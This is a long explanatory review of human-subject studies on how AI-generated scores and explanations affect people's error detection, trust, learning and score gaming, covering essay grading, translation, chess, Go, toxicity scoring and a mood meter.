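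Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They first gave all their ratings without help. In a second round, they saw EduPanel's score and rationale for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own rating. The researchers told them that EduPanel could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were deliberately wrong.

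On the 86 scores that the researchers had left unchanged, the experts' ratings differed from the reference ratings by an average of 0.87 points before the experts saw EduPanel's output and 0.73 points afterwards. Eight of the 12 experts improved.

The 26 valid planted errors were 9 scores that were too high and 17 that were too low, each at least two points from EduPanel's real score. Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if an expert rated their agreement at 1 or 2. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and only 55% of the four-point errors, which put the score at the wrong end of the scale.

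The study also reports an AUC of 0.77, a measure of how well the agreement ratings separate faulty scores from correct ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one planted error and one correct score, the planted error will have the lower agreement rating about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Many planted errors got a 3, which is lower than the rating for a typical correct score but too high to count as an objection, so the AUC does not mean that experts caught 77% of the errors.

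The AUC also does not measure how often an objection is justified, because that depends on how common faulty scores are. In this comparison, about a quarter of the scores were planted errors, and roughly 59% of the experts' objections were justified. If only one score in 20 were faulty, experts with the same catch and false alarm rates would make 22 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones per 1,000 scores.

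### Why the experts seldom changed their ratings

Experts revised their own rating in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a problem without changing their ratings. But the experts had already rated each video, so keeping their rating was often the right response to a planted error. Only 17% of the revisions after planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the reference, which is about 11 of the 312 ratings with a planted error.

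A teacher who reviews a grade that software has already entered is in a different position, because the grade stands if she disagrees but does nothing. Making their own ratings first may also have helped the experts notice errors. In the apartment price experiments, people who made estimates before seeing the model corrected its mistakes about as well whether or not they could see its coefficients.

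Several features of the design make it hard to say how much EduPanel helped:

- One researcher set the reference ratings after reading the experts' first ratings, their discussion and EduPanel's comments. If a comment wrongly persuaded this researcher, experts who accepted it would have appeared to improve. With references based only on the experts' first ratings, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points instead of 0.14.
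- No group rated the videos a second time without EduPanel, so some of the gain could come from practice.
- No group saw the scores without the rationales. The study therefore can't show whether the reasons helped experts catch errors or made the errors more convincing.
- The researchers dropped 8 of 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or would have needed outside knowledge. They also left six of EduPanel's own larger mistakes out of the detection comparison. Real faults are probably harder to catch.

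Experts also agreed with one another more after seeing EduPanel's output. They may all have noticed something they had previously missed, but seeing the same wrong suggestion would also have brought their ratings closer together.

One EduPanel comment corrected an error that all 12 experts had accepted. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. One expert said that they lacked the knowledge to judge this point. The experts could check the comment in a biology textbook instead of relying on EduPanel.

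### Explaining answers that people cannot work out themselves

The false trust, translation and content reporting studies apply to scores only by analogy, because their participants judged exam answers, translations and legal categories, which counted as right or wrong. The translation study comes closest to scoring, because its aids assessed the quality of a piece of work. Unlike the EduPanel study, all three included groups that saw different kinds of explanation.

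Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that high school graduates could follow but seldom solve. The study had five groups of 25 people. Each participant saw a language model's answers to eight problems, half of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

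One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model had written before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. For the remaining groups, a different model afterwards wrote an explanation that either justified the answer or gave arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
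|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

People rated the one-sided justification the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and it led them to accept the most wrong answers. It could hardly have helped them understand this, because a different model had written it to defend an answer that already existed.

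A smooth justification may also hide signs that an answer is wrong. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. Most of the answers that followed unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was a useful clue. However, people rated the trace after judging the answer, and some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

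The advantage of two-sided arguments is less certain than Palod and colleagues suggest. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements and could be due to chance. By their own figures, the summary also led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although they write that only the two-sided arguments had this effect.

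Their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest without any explanation, at 47.3%, and fell to 43.9% with the one-sided justification. The justification increased acceptance of correct answers more than of wrong ones, so it contained some useful information, but a user who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers would still have done worse with it.

Other results are more favourable to ordinary rationales. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a language model's explanation found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for those who saw explanations by human experts and 27.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Each group had only 20 people.

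A separate experiment in the same study used visual puzzles and showed participants the AI's output in stages. They solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation, even though the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

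*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a small test in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If the model was usually right, the volunteers could have improved just by following it, so the overall gain in accuracy doesn't show that they noticed its mistakes.

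### Checking a translation without knowing the language

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) studied users who could not judge the AI's work directly. English speakers with little or no Spanish decided whether translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were not safe to share. Participants made each decision without help and then again with one of four aids. The analysis included 18 people per aid.

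| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish text | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.83 |
| Written explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.39 |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.39 |
| Questions answered from both texts | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.39 |

The last aid was a table of questions about the guidance, each with one answer based on the original English and another based on the Spanish, which software had translated back into English. If the answers differed, the translation might be wrong. People with this table did significantly better than people with highlights or written explanations, but they did not rate it as more helpful than the written explanations.

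The same language model wrote the explanations and the question tables, so the difference did not come from using a better model for the tables. In one example, the original said that most cases in children were mild or moderate and that some children developed pneumonia. The Spanish version changed "moderate" to "critical" and "pneumonia" to "severe pneumonia". The explanation described the translation as mostly accurate and identified only the second error. The translation back into English contained both "mild or severe" and "severe pneumonia", so a reader could find both errors by comparing it with the original.

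Checking a translation by translating it back can introduce a new error or hide an old one. The researchers also used artificial errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones. With every aid except the written explanation, participants were significantly better at approving good translations than at catching bad ones. The question table therefore left many dangerous translations undetected, even though it gave the best results overall.

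### Arguments for several options

When users can judge the material themselves, the main danger may be that they stop considering alternatives. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a mock social network and chose which law each post broke. One group had no AI, another saw a single suggested law with a rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected.

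Each person with AI help reported two posts, and the AI was right about one and wrong about the other. In the version with several laws, the AI's error was to give stronger arguments for the wrong law.

| Correct choice of law | Single suggestion with rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Two-sided arguments helped most when the suggested law was wrong but close to the right one, such as public incitement to crime instead of hate speech. They helped less when the suggested law had nothing to do with the post, because people rejected such suggestions more often anyway.

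The difference when the AI was right was not statistically significant. If the figures are taken at face value, two-sided arguments would produce more correct reports overall when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven. Decisions also took longer with two-sided arguments. When the AI was right, the median time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 seconds for a single suggestion.

The arguments may not fully explain the improvement. The ordinary version highlighted one law on the screen and the two-sided version did not, so removing the highlight might have helped by itself. Some laws also had only minimal or placeholder arguments, which may have made them easy to rule out. People chose the right law more often with two-sided arguments, but two trained coders found that the reasons they gave for their reports were no better than with a single suggestion or no AI.

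### What the user can check

When a rationale is merely persuasive, the user can judge it only by how reasonable it sounds. "The essay develops its argument thoroughly" could accompany a 70, a 78 or an 85, and the teacher can't point to anything in the essay that would prove it wrong. She can check "Paragraphs two and five make the same point" by comparing the paragraphs. Fok and Weld consider this kind of verification necessary for an explanation to improve a decision. EduPanel's comment on meiosis and the translations back into English both allow it.

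A rationale can mislead by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. A comment that correctly praises three examples in the padded essay won't alert the teacher to the repetition. Presenting arguments for and against addresses this problem. For a score, the arguments would be reasons to raise it and reasons to lower it, though none of these studies tested that. The teacher would still have to decide how many points the reasons are worth, as the Thai examiners did.

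A school needs essays that teachers have already graded to find out whether the model is generally too generous, because a rationale for one essay can't show this. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, comparing a model's scores with human scores for 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the error that such a comparison could correct.

The teacher can still test whether length affected the score of 78 by resubmitting the essay without the repeated paragraphs. She should score each version several times because the score may vary by chance.

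## Learning from explained scores

The student whose essay scored 62 reads the explanation, revises the essay and gets 70. She may have become a better writer, but she may also have learned what the grader rewards or found a way to gain points without improving the essay. The higher score doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers need a separate test for each.

| What the user learned | How researchers test it | What it could look like with the essay grader |
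|---|---|---|
| How the tool scores | Users predict its scores for new cases or describe what affects them | She predicts that a longer essay will score higher |
| How to do the task better | Users work without the tool before and after using it, and an independent judge or answer key marks the work | She writes her next essay without the grader, and a teacher gives it a better grade |
| How to raise the score without doing the task better | Researchers compare the tool's score with an independent judgement of the same work | She pads the essay, which raises the score but not the teacher's grade |

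A student who discovers that the grader rewards length can respond by developing an argument she had cut short, or by padding. Knowing how a tool scores also doesn't guarantee better judgement. In the apartment price experiments, people who saw the two-input formula became good at predicting the model's output but did not correct its worst mistake.

Tests of task learning need a comparison group too, because people get better at most tasks simply by practising.

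### Advice that improves answers without teaching

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested task learning with questions about food. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre). Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each of the eight facts had three questions, which were mixed in with questions about the other facts. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact.

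The help varied from fact to fact. For some facts, participants answered and then found out whether they were right. For others, they also read a one-sentence explanation after answering. For the rest, they got advice from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, which took a different form in each experiment. The researchers said the assistant was right most of the time, but it was always right.

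To measure learning, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a participant had made:

gain = (share correct after − share correct before) / (1 − share correct before)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% correct has made half of the possible improvement, a gain of 0.5. If a participant got worse, the researchers divided the drop by the participant's starting score.

| Participants | What the AI provided | Gain while helped | Later gain | Later gain after "right" or "wrong" only | Later gain after feedback with an explanation |
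|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 268 | The same, after participants gave their own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 221 | Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved answers on the spot. But when the help included a recommendation, participants later knew no more than if they had only heard "right" or "wrong". When they got the explanation alone, they learned as much as from feedback with an explanation. A replication with 300 people had the same result. (The paper also gives the size of the replication as 270, but its breakdown by gender adds up to 300.)

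A participant who reads only that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still has to work out which meal to choose. If the screen shows a recommendation, she can skip that step, and many people apparently did.

The result of the experiment with 268 people is harder to explain. Asking participants to commit to an answer first was not enough to make them learn from the sentence they then read, although the same kind of sentence taught them a fact when it came as feedback. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback on their answer more carefully than optional advice, or that participants simply accepted or rejected the recommended meal.

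No single experiment compared an explanation alone with a recommendation and explanation together, so this comparison is between people in different experiments. Most participants in the first experiment were volunteers, while most in the third were paid. The replication used only volunteers, so payment is unlikely to explain the difference. The page layout could explain it, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal otherwise.

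The first experiment took about six minutes, so "learning" here means remembering a fact for a few minutes. Since the assistant never made a mistake, the experiments can't show what happens when people work hard to understand a wrong explanation. They might learn the error thoroughly, as one of the Merlin users feared.

Explanations alone helped people who enjoy thinking hard about problems more than those who enjoy it less, with later gains of 0.39 and 0.26 respectively. With ordinary feedback, the two groups learned about the same amount.

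### Explaining why another answer is better

Most explanations justify the AI's own answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) instead explained why the AI's answer was better than the one a person would probably give.

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. In the study's example, a person would likely choose resistance training for her, while the AI recommends Pilates.

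The recommendation comes from a linear formula that scores each exercise by how well it matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences. The researchers estimated the formula's weights twice, once from the choices of a kinesiology expert and once from those of ordinary people. The exercise that scores highest under the expert's weights is the right answer, and the ordinary people's weights predict what a user is likely to choose.

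To build the explanation, the software used the expert's weights to calculate the contributions for both exercises, then subtracted one set from the other. Suppose Pilates gets 3 points for flexibility and 1 for muscle, resistance training gets 0 and 2, and everything else is equal. The differences are +3 for flexibility and −1 for muscle. The language model GPT-4 then put the differences into words. Participants read that resistance training may build more muscle but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

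In the experiment, 628 people made five choices without help, 14 with the AI's help and five more without it. The AI was correct about 71% of the time.

| Help during the 14 choices | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
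| Contrast with the likely human answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the contrast with the likely answer learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and they did about as well while they had help. Unlike in the nutrition experiments, people learned even though they saw a recommendation.

It is less certain that the explanation has to anticipate the user's answer. Explanations that used the likely answer as the contrast were only marginally better than those that used a random alternative. Those that used the participant's own answer, which should be the ideal comparison, were not significantly better than ordinary explanations. Contrasts also did not reduce over-reliance. The study's design may explain this, since whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative shown was even worse.

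The average accuracy reported for people without help may be too low. Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants with less than 20% accuracy from the groups that had AI, but apparently not from the group without it, which averaged about 31%. This makes every kind of explanation look better compared with no help, but it does not affect the comparison between explanations.

How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, so a satisfaction survey would not have identified the best explanation.

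The answer key came from the same expert weights as the correct recommendations, so participants who improved had learned to choose as the formula does. If the formula captures the expert's judgement well, this is a real skill, but people could learn a flawed formula in the same way.

### Applying this to scores

An essay grader could show a student the reasons for her score first, and reveal the score only after she has predicted it or revised her essay. The nutrition experiments make this idea plausible but did not test it, and the reasons for a score differ in important ways from the facts in those experiments.

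"Avocados are a significant source of fat" is a fact about food that holds outside the Meal Assistant. A student who thinks hard about "Length: −5 points" learns how this grader works, because the deduction is specific to it. A comment such as "paragraphs two and five make the same point" would teach her more about writing.

The student would also need something to work out. If she sees a baseline of 71 and contributions of −5 and −4, she only has to add them up to get the score. Hiding the points would give her more to think about, but she needs them to notice a faulty weight. The grader could show the reasons first, then the points after she has predicted the score.

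Contrasts are easier to adapt. The student expected 75, perhaps because she thought her essay was of average length and had only one grammar mistake. With the linear grader, that essay would get 0 points for length and −2 × (1 − 3) = +4 for mistakes, which added to 71 makes 75. Her actual essay is shorter and has five mistakes:

| | Compared with the average essay | Compared with what she expected |
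|---|---|---|
| Length | −5 | −5 |
| Grammar mistakes | −4 | −8 |
| Total | −9, from 71 to 62 | −13, from 75 to 62 |

Length lowered the student's score the most relative to the average essay, but grammar lowered it the most relative to what she expected, because she had overlooked four mistakes. She can learn about her proofreading only from the comparison with her expectation. To make that comparison, the grader would have to get her expectation from her or predict it from other students' guesses.

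### Chess moves explained in words

Chess offers better evidence about scores because chess engines score positions. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, used Stockfish, an engine that combines more than 100 weighted factors, such as a player's number of legal moves and the danger to the king. Their program picked out the factors that mattered most to a move's rating and turned them into a sentence.

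Sixty people who knew the rules of chess but were not experts played simplified endgames against Stockfish on three consecutive days. Each day they played nine games, and all groups except one got help in the middle three. One of the groups that got help saw the best move highlighted. Another also read reasons taken from the engine's rating, and the last read these reasons plus facts the researchers added about whether a move would capture a piece, give check or lead to checkmate.

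Only the group that read reasons with added facts won significantly more of its unaided games than the groups with no help or highlighted moves. Reasons based on the rating alone made no significant difference. The two groups that read reasons did not differ significantly from each other, and with 60 people in four groups, the study could detect only large effects. It therefore can't show how much the added facts contributed.

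The explanation that did best was not a strict account of the score, because the added facts were not part of the engine's rating. A beginner can probably do more with "this leads to checkmate" than with a remark about mobility. When the goal is learning, a true and useful reason may be worth including even if it played no part in the score. The same reason would be harmful to a user looking for faults, who would be checking something the tool never used.

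These players saw a recommended move together with its explanation and still learned, unlike people in the first nutrition experiment. Gajos and Mamykina point out that chess players typically think hard about the game anyway, so the result may not carry over to tasks people want to finish quickly.

### Learning by choice on a chess website

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied chess players who could choose whether to get feedback, unlike participants in an experiment, who get an explanation whether they want one or not. On the free website Lichess, players can ask the chess engine Stockfish to analyse a finished game. The analysis scores each move and shows how much advantage the player gained or lost and what the best move would have been, but it does not give reasons in words.

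The researchers collected 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against computer opponents over more than five years, up to 50 per person. Lichess shows whether a game has been analysed but not who analysed it. In games against a computer, it was almost certainly the human player. They measured performance by move accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Players analysed 15% of their games. They were about twice as likely to analyse a win (21%) as a loss (11%), although they should have more to learn from losses. Their later accuracy was about 0.05 points higher for each loss they had analysed and about 0.05 points lower for each win, with no overall gain.

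Even the apparent benefit of analysing losses may not come from the analysis. A keen player who studies a defeat probably also practises puzzles, and would improve without the engine. To isolate the effect of analysis, Riedl and Bogert looked for differences in use that had little to do with how keen a player was. They used two measures: whether the player had discovered the analysis feature yet, and how many games other people analysed that day, which should drop when the feature is hard to reach.

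They predicted from these circumstances when each player would use the analysis. They treated use that the prediction did not explain as a sign of motivation, and adjusted for it when estimating the effect on performance. They made a similar correction for losing. After these corrections, the benefit of analysing losses and the harm of analysing wins both disappeared.

This correction is imperfect because keen players probably discover the feature sooner, which would link the date of discovery to motivation. The data also don't show whether a player spent half an hour on an analysis or clicked through it in ten seconds. Some players may have learned a lot from careful study, even if the average player gained nothing.

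Riedl and Bogert also conclude that access to the analysis widened the skill gap. Stronger players were more likely to analyse their losses. Each analysis was associated with a gain of 0.037 accuracy points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half. If these gains added up, 20 analysed games would correspond to 0.74 points for a stronger player and 0.42 for a weaker one.

But the researchers acknowledge that they did not correct these figures for motivation, so the stronger players might have pulled ahead even without the analysis. The players who gained most alongside the analysis were already ahead, which is a reason to doubt that free access will help weaker players catch up, but the study does not show that the analysis caused the gap to grow.

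The study has firmer evidence that the analysis feature makes players' openings less varied. In the 15 days after updates to the feature, players across the site used a less varied set of opening moves than before, whereas after other updates they used a more varied set. People who learn from the same engine may come to play alike, and sharing an automated grader might have a similar effect on students' writing.

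### Professional Go players

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Modern Go programs display each player's estimated chance of winning and how it would change with a different move. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) uses these estimates to measure the quality of players' moves. If the program's best move would leave a player with a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move leaves 50%, the move counts as a loss of 5 percentage points. The study applied this measure to 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals.

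*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) compared 5.8 million human Go moves with the best moves of a superhuman program. The quality of human play stayed fairly flat from 1950 to 2016. It rose substantially after AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017.

The same kind of program that players train with also rated their moves. This would be a serious problem with an essay grader, because a student could learn to imitate whatever the grader rewards. In Go, a move's rating is an estimate of who will win, and the rating does not affect the result of the game. Ratings from a program that beats every human player are credible, so learning to make moves that it rates highly is close to learning to play better.

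There is still no comparison group of professionals who lived through the same years without the programs. Riedl and Bogert add that earlier studies of learning from AI in games did not observe who was using it. Some of the change also began before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Professionals now sustain more of this dependence, as the programs do, but the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, and peaked between 2016 and 2019.

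Stronger players have less tension in their games than weaker ones, so more tension does not necessarily mean better play. Cerioli and colleagues also found that people err more often in balanced positions as the fights of the middle game accumulate. They suggest that people have learned to enter more complex positions but still find them hard to handle.

Learning is easier to see in Go, possibly because professionals have good reason to study a program's judgements closely, whereas a Lichess player may only be curious about one game. However, neither the Go studies nor the Lichess study measured how much effort people put in.

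### Effort before asking for help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) did measure a form of effort. In the study, 124 people solved puzzles by arranging six objects in the only order that satisfied five clues. They first worked without help for about 8 minutes. For the next 20 minutes, some could ask an AI for help, and each request revealed the correct position of one object. Everyone then worked without help again. Participants earned 1 point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request.

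People who never asked for help almost doubled their speed between the first and last phases, from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute. Without this comparison, any improvement among people who used the AI might have seemed due to it.

| Help in the middle phase | Improvement, in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|
| None available | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 1.32 |

The pattern suggests that cheap help slowed learning, but the difference between cheap help and no help was not significant by the usual standard. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help.

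The researchers also calculated what share of the middle phase each person spent working alone before asking for help. This share predicted improvement, but the number of requests did not. Each extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter solving times in the last phase. The estimate is barely statistically significant, and participants chose how long to work alone, so more determined people may have both waited longer and improved more.

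This seems to conflict with the nutrition experiment, in which people answered first and learned nothing extra, but the tasks require different things. Participants in the nutrition experiment had to take in facts they couldn't work out for themselves, such as how much fat an avocado contains. Puzzle solvers already had the clues and needed practice in combining them. Writing an essay takes both new information and practice. A student who confuses "its" and "it's" needs someone to tell her the rule, while a student whose argument wanders may learn more by trying to fix it before she reads any comments.

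The AI in this study gave people part of the solution without explaining why, so its help was more like a recommendation than an explained score. Still, the study illustrates why researchers have to remove the tool before testing for learning. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's final performance from the middle phase, they overestimated it for those who had used the AI and underestimated it for those who had not.

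### Lowering a toxicity score

Many online platforms use software to flag abusive comments. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that shows users a model's toxicity score, from 0 to 100, while they edit a comment. The tool underlines the words that the model weighs most heavily and provides counterfactual explanations by suggesting replacements that would lower the score. An early paper on the tool, *RECAST* (2020), gives the example of replacing "idiotic" with "nonsensical".

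The underlining reflects the model's attention, the weight it gives to each word while processing the text. Wright and colleagues chose this method because it was fast and mostly picked the same words as a slower method did, and as they did themselves when reading 50 comments. Agreement with human readers does not show that the underlining accurately reflects which words influenced the model's score.

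Fifty people each edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor and then four others with RECAST. Afterwards, 80% agreed that the tool helped them understand what the model labels as toxic. Many wrote that the model reacts to individual words more than to meaning, and some noticed that it flags harmless slang. When one participant tested this, a profane declaration of loyalty to a friend scored 100%, and a politely worded hope that someone would not wake up tomorrow scored 2%.

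These people had learned how the tool scores and had found a flaw in it by changing the text and watching the score. Wright and colleagues asked 1,458 other people to rate the edited comments to see whether they were also less toxic. The raters saw the original comment and two edits, one made with RECAST and one without, and did not know which was which.

The model classified 9.9% of the comments edited without RECAST as toxic, but only 2.4% of those edited with it. Human raters, however, generally found the comments edited without the tool less toxic. Both kinds of edit kept the original meaning equally often. People who had a score to lower replaced the words that raised it and left more of the hostility in place, while those without a score had to rely on their own sense of what was offensive.

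Everyone edited without the tool first, so tiredness may have made the later edits worse, but it would not explain why the model gave those same edits much better scores. The result is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve it directly.

Explanations can make it easier to game a score, because they show users exactly what to change. People have also edited their text to move a mood meter. The Korean student who kept rewording a sentence to raise its score wasn't trying to game it. Users who can't judge the work themselves may not know that they are gaming the score.

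### Rising scores in a writing game

In *The Brand War*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried a web-based game of the same name with 29 university students in Taiwan. Students competed for an imaginary marketing job by writing a 500-word story in English about a brand. They had an hour to write and could submit their draft up to five times to a language model, GPT-4.1, which returned scores from 0 to 100 for content, mechanics and structure, without suggestions for improvement. Students could also use a submission to destroy one of a rival's, and five did.

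The average score rose from about 66 on the first submission to about 81 on the fifth, but most of this rise reflects a change in which students were submitting. Nineteen students submitted at least one draft, and only three chose to submit five. The average student gained 3.7 points from first to last submission. That average includes eight students who submitted only once and so could not gain; the other 11 gained about 6 points each on average.

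Even this smaller gain was measured using scores from GPT-4.1, the same language model that gave students the feedback. A student who learned that the model gives higher scores to a certain kind of opening could have raised their score without writing a better story.

The instructor also graded the final stories using the same criteria. Students who had used the AI feedback averaged 76.9 and the others 70.4, but with so few students, the difference was not statistically significant. Students also chose whether to use the feedback, so those who used it may already have been better or keener writers.

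Huang and colleagues put more weight on the correlation of 0.72 between the model's last score for each student and the instructor's grade. The correlation shows that the model and the instructor ranked the students in a similar order, but it can't show that the rise in scores was genuine. If every student had found a trick that added 10 points to the model's score and nothing to the instructor's grade, the correlation would have been the same.

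To find out whether the stories improved, the instructor would have had to grade the first and last drafts without knowing which was which. Testing whether the students had become better writers would have required them to write another story later without the AI, alongside a group that had spent the same hour writing without scores.

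## How an explanation changes trust in a score

The student who expected 75 and got 62 has a reason to doubt the grader before she reads any explanation. Her 13-point gap between the expected score and the actual one is called an expectation violation. Experiments with mood ratings and essay grades suggest that an explanation's effect on trust depends heavily on this gap. The same explanation can increase trust when the score is far from what the user expected and reduce it when the score matches.

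### A mood meter with coloured words

*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) examines a program called the E-meter, which rates how positive a piece of writing is on a scale from 0 to 100. It is a linear model with a weight for each of 600 words. The researchers trained it on 6,249 short entries in which 164 people had described daily experiences and rated their own mood. The model was not very accurate on new entries, accounting for a quarter of the variation in mood and missing by about 16 points on average.

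While people wrote, a gauge filled up and turned green if the text was positive, or emptied and turned red if it was negative. A second version also coloured each word by its effect on the score. Both versions used the same model.

Twelve students first tried the E-meter while thinking aloud. Of those who saw only the gauge, half worked out roughly what it was doing. One suspected it was responding to tone of voice. The colours cleared up some of this confusion. A student who had written about a best friend's arrest could see that the model had counted "best friend" as positive. But the colours confused another student, who had assumed the gauge compared the number of positive and negative words. In fact, one strongly negative word can outweigh several mildly positive ones.

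In the main study, 41 people recruited online wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Of these, 23 saw only the gauge and 18 also saw coloured words. Afterwards, they rated on seven-point scales how positive their writing was, how positive the E-meter had judged it to be, and how accurate the E-meter was. The expectation violation was the difference between the first two ratings. If someone considered their text "strongly negative" (1) and thought the meter had called it "slightly negative" (3), the violation was 2. People gave these ratings after seeing the score, so the "expectation" is their own opinion of the text, which the score may have influenced.

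For people who saw only the gauge, the gap and perceived accuracy had a correlation of −0.90, which is unsurprising because they had little else to judge the meter by. With coloured words, the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant. A group of 18 is too small to rule out a link, but the link was clearly weaker than in the gauge-only group.

### Who found the meter more accurate

The researchers used a regression to estimate how the colours changed perceived accuracy at different gaps:

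perceived accuracy = 6.99 − a × gap − b × colours + 1.06 × gap × colours

Here "colours" is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for the others. The last term is an interaction, which lets the effect of the colours depend on the gap.

The published table gives a = 1.74 and b = 1.41, but it seems to contain a mistake. The standard errors, 0.601 for a and 0.198 for b, don't fit the p-values, which are below 0.0001 for a and 0.007 for b. Swapping only the standard errors would give b a p-value of about 0.025. Swapping the coefficients as well reproduces both p-values and also fits the two correlations, so the correct values are probably a = 1.41 and b = 1.74. The predictions are similar either way:

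| Gap between own rating and meter | Gauge only, as published | Coloured words, as published | Gauge only, if swapped | Coloured words, if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

When the meter agreed with people's own view of their writing, those who saw coloured words thought it less accurate than those who saw only the gauge did. When it differed from their view by 2 or more points, those who saw coloured words thought it more accurate.

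Seventeen of the 41 said they had changed their writing to influence the meter. Accounting for this did not significantly change the result.

### Two reactions to "not thrilled"

One participant wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter treated "thrilled" as very positive. A model that adds up scores for single words cannot account for "not" reversing the meaning of the word after it.

The participant's reading of this error depends on what they thought of the score. If the score seemed right, the coloured word suggests that the meter was right partly by luck. *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), a shorter paper on the same 41 people, quotes another user who noticed such an error, which the gauge alone would not have revealed: "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green."

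If the score seemed wrong, the same coloured word shows why. The meter was evidently scoring the text but mishandled a negation, which is less worrying than a meter that moves at random. Some people who saw no colours guessed that the meter was measuring how fast they typed. The participant who was "not thrilled" also commented that the meter had done a good job overall despite getting several things wrong, so one person could have both reactions.

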